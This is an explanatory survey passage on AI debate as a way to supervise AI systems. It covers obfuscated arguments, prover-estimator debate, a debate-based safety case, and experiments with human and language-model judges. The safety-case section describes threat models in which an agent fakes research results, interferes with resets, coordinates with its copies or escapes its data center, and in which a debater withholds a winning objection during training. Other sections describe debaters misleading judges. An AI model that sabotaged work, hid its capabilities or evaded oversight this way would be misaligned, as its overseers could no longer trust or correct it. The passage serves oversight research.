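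So Ben guesses, Ada splits the half he picked, and he has to guess again. It takes about 1,024 splits to reach a single number that the judge can try, and Ben's chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2^1024. He will almost certainly lead the judge to a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and lose. In the sum of eight numbers, the honest debater could always find the false half by adding up its numbers.

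Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because Ben might convince the judge that factoring is too hard for his silence to be strong evidence. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for any of these questions, and nothing obvious distinguished such arguments from honest ones.

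They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Ada picks a statement X that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues that X is true and that X implies F. If X is false, her first step is wrong, and if X is true, her second step is wrong, because F is false. She can support each step in the same way with a new statement, which gives four steps with exactly one wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right.

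Ben can only answer that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Ben could say the same about a long, sound argument. In one pair of honest arguments about physics, the researchers had laid out less than half of each and already had around 30 claims. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side. An expert who has worked through many similar problems might sense that an argument is suspicious, but that experience is hard to pass on to a judge.

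Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably turn up a flaw if its conclusion were false. An argument could meet this condition by being small, or by having a conclusion that would survive a few mistakes. Debate limited to such arguments would solve only problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker, and not all of PSPACE.

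### Ben estimates and Ada chooses

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate in which Ada, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Ben, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Ben doesn't have to point to the flaw.

1. Ada gives her answer, and Ben states the probability that the claim in question is true.
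2. Ada says whether his probability is too low, too high or about right, and supports her view with a few subclaims.
3. Ben gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false but he doesn't know which.
4. Ada picks a subclaim to contest, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that one.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the last subclaim. A copy of Ada that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for it, so she can't tailor that evidence to the dispute.

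Ada earns points when Ben's probabilities contradict each other or the judge, if she correctly said whether they were too high or too low. Ben loses whatever she gains. The designer chooses the number of levels, d, and a number ρ (rho), which sets how much more each round counts than the one before.

| Stage | Ada's average reward |
|---|---|
| Ben's first estimate | The probability he gives her answer ÷ ρ^(d+1) |
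| Ben's estimates for new subclaims, with k levels left | s × (the probability they imply for the contested claim − his earlier probability for it) ÷ ρᵏ |
| The judge's ruling | s × (1 if true or 0 if false − Ben's last probability) |

Here s is +1 if Ada said Ben's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The first two rewards depend on random answers drawn from Ben's probabilities, so in a single debate they may differ from these averages.

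### One claim through two levels

Suppose the question is whether a painting is by Vermeer. Everyone agrees to accept the attribution if at least two of three claims hold: its ownership records are sound, its pigments are from his lifetime, and its brushwork matches his. The pigment claim holds if at least two of three samples pass. There are two levels, and ρ is 2.

The painting is genuine and every subclaim is true, but Ben tries to get it rejected. Ada says "too low" each time and contests his estimate for the pigments, then the one for the blue sample.

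| What Ben estimates | His probabilities | Ada's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The painting is genuine | 40% | 0.40 ÷ 8 = 0.050 |
| Records, pigments, brushwork | 50%, 40%, 40% | (0.40 − 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0 |
| Blue, white and red samples | 90% each | (0.972 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.286 |
| The judge confirms the blue sample | 90% | 1 − 0.90 = 0.100 |

Ben loses nothing by his second set of estimates, because if the three subclaims are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least two hold. His third set is inconsistent. If each sample has a 90% chance of passing, the subclaim about the pigments has a 97.2% chance of holding, not 40%. Had he stayed consistent by giving the samples 50%, 40% and 40%, Ada would have contested one of the 40% samples and earned 0.60 from the judge's ruling.

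Ada's total is 0.436. If Ben had given 100% throughout, she would have earned only 0.125. Understating the first probability by 60 points saves him 0.075, but the proof shows that he loses at least 0.15 later as a result, however he spreads the error over the subclaims.

This also avoids Demski's problem with zero-sum scores, under which a debater whose lie is refuted loses only the points the lie gained. Here each round counts twice as much as the last, and the debate can't end before the judge rules.

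### Why Ben doesn't have to find the flaw

Now suppose the painting is a forgery. Only one of the three subclaims is true, and neither debater knows which. Ben gives the painting a 0% chance of being genuine and says that exactly one subclaim holds, so he gives each a probability of one third. These estimates are consistent, because two subclaims can't hold if exactly one does.

Ada can now contest any subclaim. If the judge ruled on it immediately and she had said "too low", she would gain two thirds of a point one time in three and lose one third of a point two times in three. Her average gain would be zero, and saying "too high" would do no better. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the subclaims that isn't reflected in Ben's probabilities.

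Under the older rules, Ben lost if he couldn't find the mistake in Ada's argument. Now Ada has to find a mistake in Ben's estimates, so she gains nothing from a flaw that neither can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

The proof takes any fixed strategy for Ada and constructs a Ben whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. It starts with a Ben who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test that Ada could run shows a difference between his probabilities and the true answers, the construction adjusts his probabilities to reduce it, stopping when no such test is left. The number of adjustments is limited, so Ben doesn't need vastly more computing power than Ada. But the proof's limit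 on his size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The construction proves that a suitable Ben exists, but training still has to find one. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was keener to see experiments.

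### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Ada is only sure to do well if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't do much damage to the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability e of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × e

at every split the debate might reach, even if the errors tend to occur together.

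| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Two of three must hold, and all three do | 1.5 |
| Two of three must hold, and exactly two do | 2 |
| Most of a large literature must agree, and two thirds does | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers must agree, and 50 do | 50 |
| All 1,000 clauses of a contract must be sound, and they are | 1,000 |

The figure for the large literature is 4 because at least a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

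The theorem has two parts:

- If Ada can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Ben does and however much computing power he has.
- Whatever strategy Ada uses, some Ben with comparable computing power can hold her average reward to (her share of right answers)/ρ^(d+1), plus a margin that shrinks as he uses more power.

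With two levels and ρ = 2, Ada can earn 0.125 if she is always right, but at most 0.075 plus the margin if she is right 60% of the time. Developers could therefore judge from her average reward whether training had worked, provided Ben was playing as well as he could. The judge can't tell from the result of one debate which answer to accept, because the guarantee concerns averages over many questions.

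A second theorem covers training. It assumes that Ada settles on a strategy first and Ben then adapts to it, so the paper recommends updating Ben several times for each update to Ada. If they get close enough to an equilibrium, Ada answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small number that sets how exact everything else must be. To get 99% right in the two-level example, she may lack an answerable argument on at most one question in 4,000, and a stable argument on at most one in 4,000. With ten levels, each limit is about one in a million.

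The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three more researchers found and fixed the error, and a corrected version with all six authors appeared in July 2026.

### Sound arguments that the rules reject

Stability rules out arguments that fail if any one of many pieces fails. Suppose Ada supports a true claim with 100 subclaims that must all hold, in a debate with one level and ρ = 2. Ben says that the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent. Ada contests one, the judge confirms that it is true, and she earns 0.01 instead of the 0.25 she would have earned from an honest Ben.

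This is exactly what an honest Ben would say about an obfuscated argument with one hidden mistake. The two situations look the same under the rules, so both arguments fail. Ada can still win if she finds a stable argument for the same claim. Setting ρ to 100 would also restore her advantage, but the rewards would become tiny, and the debate would be no more efficient than checking subclaims at random.

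Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, while scientific conclusions often rest on many overlapping studies. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave the rest to prover-estimator debate. But it isn't clear how many other questions have stable arguments, and some may have only unstable ones even when both debaters know the answer.

### Picking a subclaim at random

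Li and colleagues later gave Ben a simpler job than estimating probabilities. Ada now says which of her subclaims are true, and her answers have to support her conclusion. Ben then either objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims or picks a subclaim at random for the next level. If his objection is right, Ada loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues until the judge checks a single claim.

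Suppose Ada says that most papers support a statistical assumption, and counts two thirds of them as supporting it. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support it. Ben can pick one of the papers she counted at random, knowing nothing about them, and have at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. If she had counted only 50 of 99, he would object. For other kinds of argument, Ben solves an optimization problem to decide how often to pick each subclaim.

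The guarantee now holds for every question instead of on average. An honest Ada can always win if she has a suitable argument. Ben has a good strategy that doesn't depend on Ada's, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable than when he has to adapt to her.

The judge may need to repeat the debate many times. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a single debate may have only a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. The judge can stop at the first debate Ada loses, because an honest Ada never loses. But to have a 99% chance of catching a lie, the judge would need to run up to 293 debates. This is still far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each split.

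The calculation assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Ada would win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. A judge who allowed a few losses would need more debates to tell an honest Ada from a dishonest one.

Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance-optimal", meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular question, not just on the hardest ones. They prove that if every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human judgments. With the figures above, being right 90% of the time takes at least 52 judgments, even for a checker that sees the whole argument and has Ben's honest help.

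This limit assumes that each claim at the bottom is a different question, and that the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. The researchers think getting around the limit might require something like reading the code of human judgment, which they consider implausible. They also leave open whether a better protocol could use Ben's ability to solve the same problems as Ada.

### What a developer would need from the verdicts

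A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The outline was written with prover-estimator debate in mind. The agent runs in an offline data center. It receives a question, works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data center. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking results.

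The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The acceptable error rate depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious damage (Z in the sketch). Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, or ten on average. That leaves the developers some margin if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but it is more than enough for sabotage that takes five. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, since nobody knows which errors the judge will miss.

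An average of ten bad actions per run could also mean 1,000 in one run and none in the next 99. The sketch therefore relies on resetting the data center so that runs can't coordinate, but it acknowledges that agents might interfere with the resets or coordinate simply because they are copies of the same system. A guarantee for every question would help, although it wouldn't by itself show how errors combine over a run.

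The sketch is limited to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Let h be the most harm one decision can do, and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. After T decisions, the total harm is at most proportional to

h × k × √T + h × ε′ × T

Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100. Retraining more often reduces only the first part, which comes from mistakes that training can correct. The second comes from mistakes that debate leaves in place. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, h would be so large that neither part would be reassuring, and retraining afterwards would be too late.

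Developers also need to know that the debaters aren't holding back during training. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Ben might know an objection that would defeat Ada but never use it. The debaters would then appear to have reached an equilibrium, and Ada's high rewards would wrongly suggest that her answers were right.

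Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, which they call a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze Ada and keep training Ben against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies, though the test is only informative if Ben isn't holding back too.

A well-trained agent may behave differently once it is in use, either because the questions are new or because it was only pretending to share the developers' aims. In the sketch, debaters therefore continue to argue over every answer and action during deployment, and the developers continue to retrain the models every k steps, using the same rewards as before. A separate checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

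The sketch still requires that human judges make no large systematic errors and that the questions have stable arguments. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so Ada could use a word in different senses in different subclaims without getting caught. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that safety cases about AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism, because it covers how to design the training and the data center as well as how to supervise the agent in use. But the sketch details only the argument about research sabotage, and leaves those about malicious code and the agent's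 escape from the data center for others to fill in.

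## Human judges who choose when to stop

Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs people who can judge debates without large systematic errors. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured how often people reach the right verdict when they decide how long a debate lasts.

In the experiment, at New York University, 19 people acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, and six were from the research team. The researchers also ran debates between copies of GPT-4, but they relied mainly on people, who were the strongest debaters they could find in 2023.

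### A story the judge can't read

Each debate was about a science fiction story, roughly 27,700 characters long, which the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The researchers picked comprehension questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. One debater defended the right answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories were fiction, judges had little to go on at the start, and in 91% of debates their first credence was between 45% and 55%.

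A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and gave a credence for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updated the credences, then either ended the debate or continued it, with questions for the debaters if needed.
4. If the debate continued, the debaters replied one after the other, and the process returned to step 3.

Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could pick a misleading passage but couldn't invent one.

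The debaters saw the judge's credence after every round, so they could guess when the debate was about to end but couldn't be sure. The researchers wanted them to always argue as if the opponent might get another reply. In early trials, debates continued until both debaters agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who didn't.

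### Paying for another round

The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero, and a judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops gets −1. As in Barnes and Christiano's scoring of uncertain claims, the logarithm makes exaggeration costly. A judge who is 80% sure but claims 95% can expect −0.92 on average, instead of −0.72.

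Suppose a judge is 80% sure of one answer and can either stop or accept a penalty for another round that should raise their confidence to 90%.

| Judge's choice | Score if the favored answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Average score, if the credence is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| Pay for one round and stop at 90% | −0.20 | −3.37 | −0.52 |

The extra round is worth paying for, since it raises the average score by 0.20 even after the charge.

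However, a judge can't sensibly expect to become surer of the *same* answer. A judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence from 80% to 90% should already be at 90%. A judge at 80% can instead expect to end up 90% sure of one answer or the other, with a seven-in-eight chance that it will be the favored answer and a one-in-eight chance that it will be the rival.

Less decisive rounds may not be worth the charge. If the next round were equally likely to move the judge from 80% up to 90% or down to 70%, it would improve the average score by 0.047. This is slightly less than the 0.05 charge, so a judge who expects no gain from later rounds should stop.

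Kovařík and Carey's rule for early stopping requires a limit on how strong the remaining arguments can be. A human judge who chooses when to stop needs only a guess about the value of more rounds, but that guess can be badly wrong, particularly if several rounds matter only in combination.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. The researchers didn't penalize debaters for length, because with such a penalty a debater who expected to lose could gain by losing faster.

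These scores aren't zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50–50, both debaters get −1, but at 90–10 one gets −0.15 and the other −3.32, an average of −1.74. Two debaters who each expected to win half the time would therefore both do better by leaving the judge undecided. Kovařík's warning about debaters with a shared interest applies here too, although it matters less for students competing on a leaderboard than for AI systems trained on the score.

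### Better than one adviser

For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. As in the debates, the judges were human and decided when to stop.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
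|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate and needed about two thirds as many rounds. The ten-point gap in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

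Calibration error is the average gap between how sure judges were and how often they were right, so an error of 0.11 means a gap of 11 percentage points. In human debates, judges were too cautious when they were less than 90% sure and too confident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

Only the judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score they could have had by stopping immediately at 50–50. Michael and colleagues attribute the other judges' low scores to the penalty for length, but the judges in human consultancy would have averaged less than −1 even without it. They were right 74% of the time, but a wrong verdict given with 95% confidence scores −4.32, which cancels the gains from several good verdicts.

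Human advisers who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so much less often. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. It also repeated quotations it had already used. Because GPT-4 argued poorly, the lack of a difference between debate and consultancy in its case is weak evidence about AI systems that can argue well.

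### Verdicts that came too soon

The researchers examined the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after switching answers, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any switch. If this had corrected all eight or so of these verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. But a judge could also switch from a right answer to a wrong one after another round. The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often stopping early did no harm.

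The charge alone doesn't explain why judges stopped so early. The researchers had set it low enough that a judge at 90% would gain from a round that added just two percentage points. They suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing. A designer who sets a charge for each round therefore has to allow for the judge's impatience too.

Extra rounds wouldn't have fixed every mistake. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so these figures overlap.

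Michael and colleagues report that human debates gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, but they don't report how accuracy changed from one round to the next. Sorting the debates by length wouldn't show whether extra rounds improve accuracy, because judges probably continued longer when the question was hard. Long debates could have the lowest accuracy even if every round helped. An experimenter would have to assign the lengths at random to measure the effect of another round.

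### What an unlimited debate would reveal

The researchers penalized longer debates because an unlimited debate would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. The two debaters could together quote up to 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of an average story. After 56 rounds they could have quoted the whole story, and the judge would have known as much as they did. Either debater could have quoted it all alone in 111 rounds, so the opponent couldn't have prevented it.

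A judge who read the whole story this way and became certain of the right answer would score −2.8, far worse than if they had stopped immediately at 50–50. The judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story, so the 84% is the accuracy of judges with limited time. Without a limit, accuracy would presumably approach the 92.5% ceiling even if the debaters' arguments were useless, as long as one of them kept quoting the story.

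Many questions have no such text behind them. If two AI systems disagree about whether a new tax would reduce poverty, no document contains the answer, so the debaters can't run out of material and the judge can't tell what share of it they have covered. A hundredth round might bring better evidence or just another plausible reply. In the debates about the stories, more rounds would eventually have led a careful reader to the truth, but in the tax debate the judge's credence might never settle, or might settle on the wrong answer.

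Michael and colleagues raise a related concern about knowledge that comes from a great many examples, such as an expert's intuition. A debater who relies on such knowledge may be right but have no short passage to point to.

### Fixed lengths and trained debaters

Parrish and colleagues had used the same set of questions in two studies published in 2022, one with single-turn debates and one with two-turn debates. Neither found a significant improvement in accuracy. Michael and colleagues think their own debates may have worked better because debaters always had to expect another reply. But the earlier judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and couldn't question the debaters, so the number of turns may not be the reason.

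Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, returned to debates of fixed length. Two copies of a small language model each made an opening statement and one reply. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on verdicts from earlier experiments, gave its confidence in the winner but couldn't extend the debate.

The researchers trained the debaters to increase the judge's final confidence in their side. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points because the debaters got better, not because the debates got longer. Training a single adviser in the same way brought no such gain.

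Arnesen and colleagues also compared ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters rewarded with the logarithm of the confidence, as in the 2023 experiment, won 41% of their debates against debaters rewarded with the confidence itself. Using the confidence itself also keeps the debaters' interests fully opposed, because their rewards always add to one.

Another comparison suggests that the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's statements, and the judge read both advisers' statements. This setup closed most of the accuracy gap between a single adviser and debate, so most of debate's advantage seems to have come from hearing both sides. Replies might help more if the debaters were better.

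### People tested before and after

More recent experiments with human judges also fix the length of the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after consultancy. AI judges imitating the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), however, found that people outperformed AI judges on the reading task.

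Neither the COVID-19 study nor the experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how accuracy changed during the debate. Carro's team asked for verdicts only before and after the debate, so the 16-point gain it measured could have come entirely from the opening statements, or accuracy could have peaked after the second turn and then fallen.

Carro's results show why a judge shouldn't stop just because they feel sure. Of the human judgments made after a debate, 61.3% were correct. Judges who said they were at least 85% confident did better, but only 75% of them were correct, even after hearing all three turns from each side.

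Carro and colleagues also had groups of people discuss the debate after reading it. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, so the extra time talking didn't help.

### Adding a reply for an AI judge

The best evidence about debate length comes from experiments in which AI judges rule on shorter and longer versions of the same debate. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both tested debates without rebuttals. The research group Arcadia Alignment did the same in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater.

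Arcadia generated many answers to each question, along with critiques and rebuttals, and favored the answers that the judge rated highest. This imitates some of the pressure of training without training the models, but it is still expensive. One question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

| Experiment | Task and judge | Effect of adding rebuttals |
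|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, normal judge | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, weakened judge | More accurate answers |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and logic, where debate helped | Same verdict in 94–99% of cases |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming and visual puzzles | More accurate answers |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proofs in Lean | Less accurate answers |

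Elasky's figures come from judges' verdicts. Kenton's and Arcadia's figures measure whether the model ends up giving better answers. That is what matters for training, but it doesn't directly show whether the judge ruled correctly.

In Elasky's experiments, accuracy leveled off after the first critique. Rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts, so the plateau can't be the result of many corrections and new mistakes cancelling out. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post on code, logic and mathematics, also found no benefit from rebuttals.

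Rebuttals may help most when the judge can't work through the problem itself. Kenton's team weakened its judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. Training under this judge with a rebuttal produced answers almost as accurate as training under the normal judge without a rebuttal. Arcadia's judge also had no room to reason, since it gave its verdict in a single word or symbol. The judges in Elasky's successful pairings usually checked the critic's claims themselves, so a rebuttal had less to add. The Lean result doesn't fit this explanation, and Arcadia warns that its sample is too small for broad conclusions.

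The extra turn didn't make the debaters more honest. With Kenton's weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice used her rebuttal to attack him in bold type and capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

These comparisons cover the first reply or two, and the AI judges couldn't stop too soon because they didn't choose when the debate ended. The 2023 judges could stop too soon, and sometimes did, but nobody assigned them a longer debate to see whether it would have changed their minds.

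## Language models that score each exchange and stop early

A judge that scores a debate as it goes could also decide when to end it. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) let GPT-3.5 make this decision as the judge, and also used it for the debaters. They tested it on 100 easier questions from the collection of story questions that Michael and colleagues had used. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either voted for one or gave the debaters feedback and asked for another round, up to a limit of five rounds.

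The judge nearly always asked for another round. Its probabilities stayed close together for four rounds and moved apart only in the fifth, when its instructions included a reminder that no rounds were left. Human judges of similar debates often made the opposite mistake and stopped too soon, but each extra round carried a penalty for them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. More recent designs fix the number of rounds or calculate when to stop from the judge's scores, instead of leaving the decision to the judge.

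### Three possible rulings on each challenge

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), a language model rules on each exchange separately. The system, CHAL, is for questions such as whether free will exists, where nobody can look up the answer and a better argument might defeat any position. Several AI agents each hold a written belief made up of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and each part has a strength from 0 to 1. In every round, the agents challenge parts of each other's beliefs. A challenged agent can refute the challenge, concede it or put off answering.

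A separate model, the adjudicator, then scores the challenger and the defender from 0 to 1 for logic and again for ethics. It has no belief of its own and doesn't know which philosophical outlook each agent argues from. Each side's total is

total = w₁ × logic score + w₂ × ethics score

where the user chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. If C is the challenger's total and D the defender's, the ruling depends on a threshold τ (tau).

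| Scores | Ruling | Effect on the defender's belief |
|---|---|---|
| C − D is at least τ | The critique is valid | The defender must weaken at least one part and record the objection as not fully answered |
| D − C is at least τ | The rebuttal is valid | The part under attack gains 0.02 in strength, up to 0.15 above its original strength |
| Anything else | Unresolved | The defender adds the question to its list of uncertainties |

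In one debate, an agent assumed that people have a non-physical soul and gave that assumption a strength of 0.6. The challenger objected that no repeatable evidence supports it, and the defender cited philosophical arguments. The adjudicator scored the challenger's logic at 0.8 and the defender's at 0.3. Only logic counted toward the total score, so the challenger led by 0.5 and won the ruling.

A ruling on one part can affect the rest of the belief. No claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it rests on, and by default the strength of the agent's whole position is

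average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of claims the agent still holds. With three claims at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, this comes to 0.525. If a lost challenge brings the third claim down to 0.3, the total falls to 0.45. The agent would then do better to withdraw that claim, which would bring the total back up to 0.5.

One weakness of rewarding successful defenses is that an agent can become more confident because its opponents argued badly. Eight failed attacks can raise its confidence in a claim from 0.6 to 0.75, even if all eight were poor.

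CHAL also gives each agent a performance score, averaged over all its exchanges. A challenger gets +1 for a valid critique, −0.5 if the rebuttal wins and 0 if the exchange is unresolved. A defender gets −1, +1 and +0.25 for the same rulings. If the adjudicator always reached a clear ruling, challenges would earn points on average if more than one in three succeeded.

Giovannelli and Kent tested three sets of weights in debates about free will. For each set, an empiricist agent debated a supernaturalist agent ten times, always from the same starting beliefs.

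| Weights | Debates in which the empiricist scored best | Debates in which the supernaturalist scored best | Final strength of their positions | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 0.46 and 0.35 | 8% |
| Half and half | 10 | 0 | 0.49 and 0.37 | 12% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 73% |

(The ethics row adds up to eleven, presumably because of a tie.) Changing the weights reversed the winner. With ethics only, two ways of combining the same rulings also gave different results. The supernaturalist had the better performance score in nine debates, but the two positions ended equally strong on average. Giovannelli and Kent attribute the unresolved exchanges to both agents arguing mostly about logic, which left the adjudicator no ethical dispute to settle.

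CHAL defines "truth" as the most defensible position, so its experiments can't show whether the adjudicator rules correctly. It also doesn't stop debates early. Every debate ran for five rounds and cost about $2.

### Scores in every round and a jury at the end

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, do stop debates early. D3 decides which of two AI-written answers is better, and the researchers count it as accurate when it agrees with human judgments. An advocate argues for each answer. After every round, the judge scores both advocates from 1 to 20 on six criteria, such as accuracy and how well they answer the opponent, and tells them how to improve. The exchange ends when one of these things happens:

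- the gap between the two scores stays about the same from one round to the next;
- the debate exceeds its budget of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for;
- the debate reaches its maximum length, which was five rounds in the experiments.

Five AI jurors then read the whole transcript and vote. They are copies of one model with different roles, such as ethics professor or social worker. If the vote is a tie, the judge's scores decide.

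D3 also has a one-round version with three advocates for each answer. The figures below are for MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role.

| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, no debate | 72.5% | 850 | $0.09 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| D3, up to five rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the jury. A single juror with no assigned role agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same as the judge without a debate. Five jurors without roles reached 81.3%, and assigning roles raised this to 85.1%. The version with more rounds did only 1.2 points better and used about 50% more tokens.

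Among 1,200 of the longer debates, 58% stopped by the second round, the first with two gaps to compare. Early stopping used 40% fewer tokens than always running five rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues made debates continue, the verdict changed in only 6% of cases, mostly ties. They also report 92% accuracy for debates that stop early, but this is hard to reconcile with the 83.5% to 86.3% they give for the same method on their three test sets.

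The 6% figure suggests that stopping early loses little compared with a longer D3 debate, but not that the verdicts are right.

### Three exchanges and several winners

A designer who scores every exchange still has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose Ada and Ben are debating what caused a damp patch on a ceiling. Ada says rain is coming through the roof, and Ben says a pipe is leaking. The scores in this example are invented and out of 20.

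| Exchange | Challenge | Reply | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada: the patch appeared the day after a storm | Ben: that could be a coincidence | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | Ben: builders repaired the roof last year | Ada: they repaired only half of it | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | Ben: the water meter keeps turning when every tap is off | Ada: the meter may be faulty | 7 | 15 |

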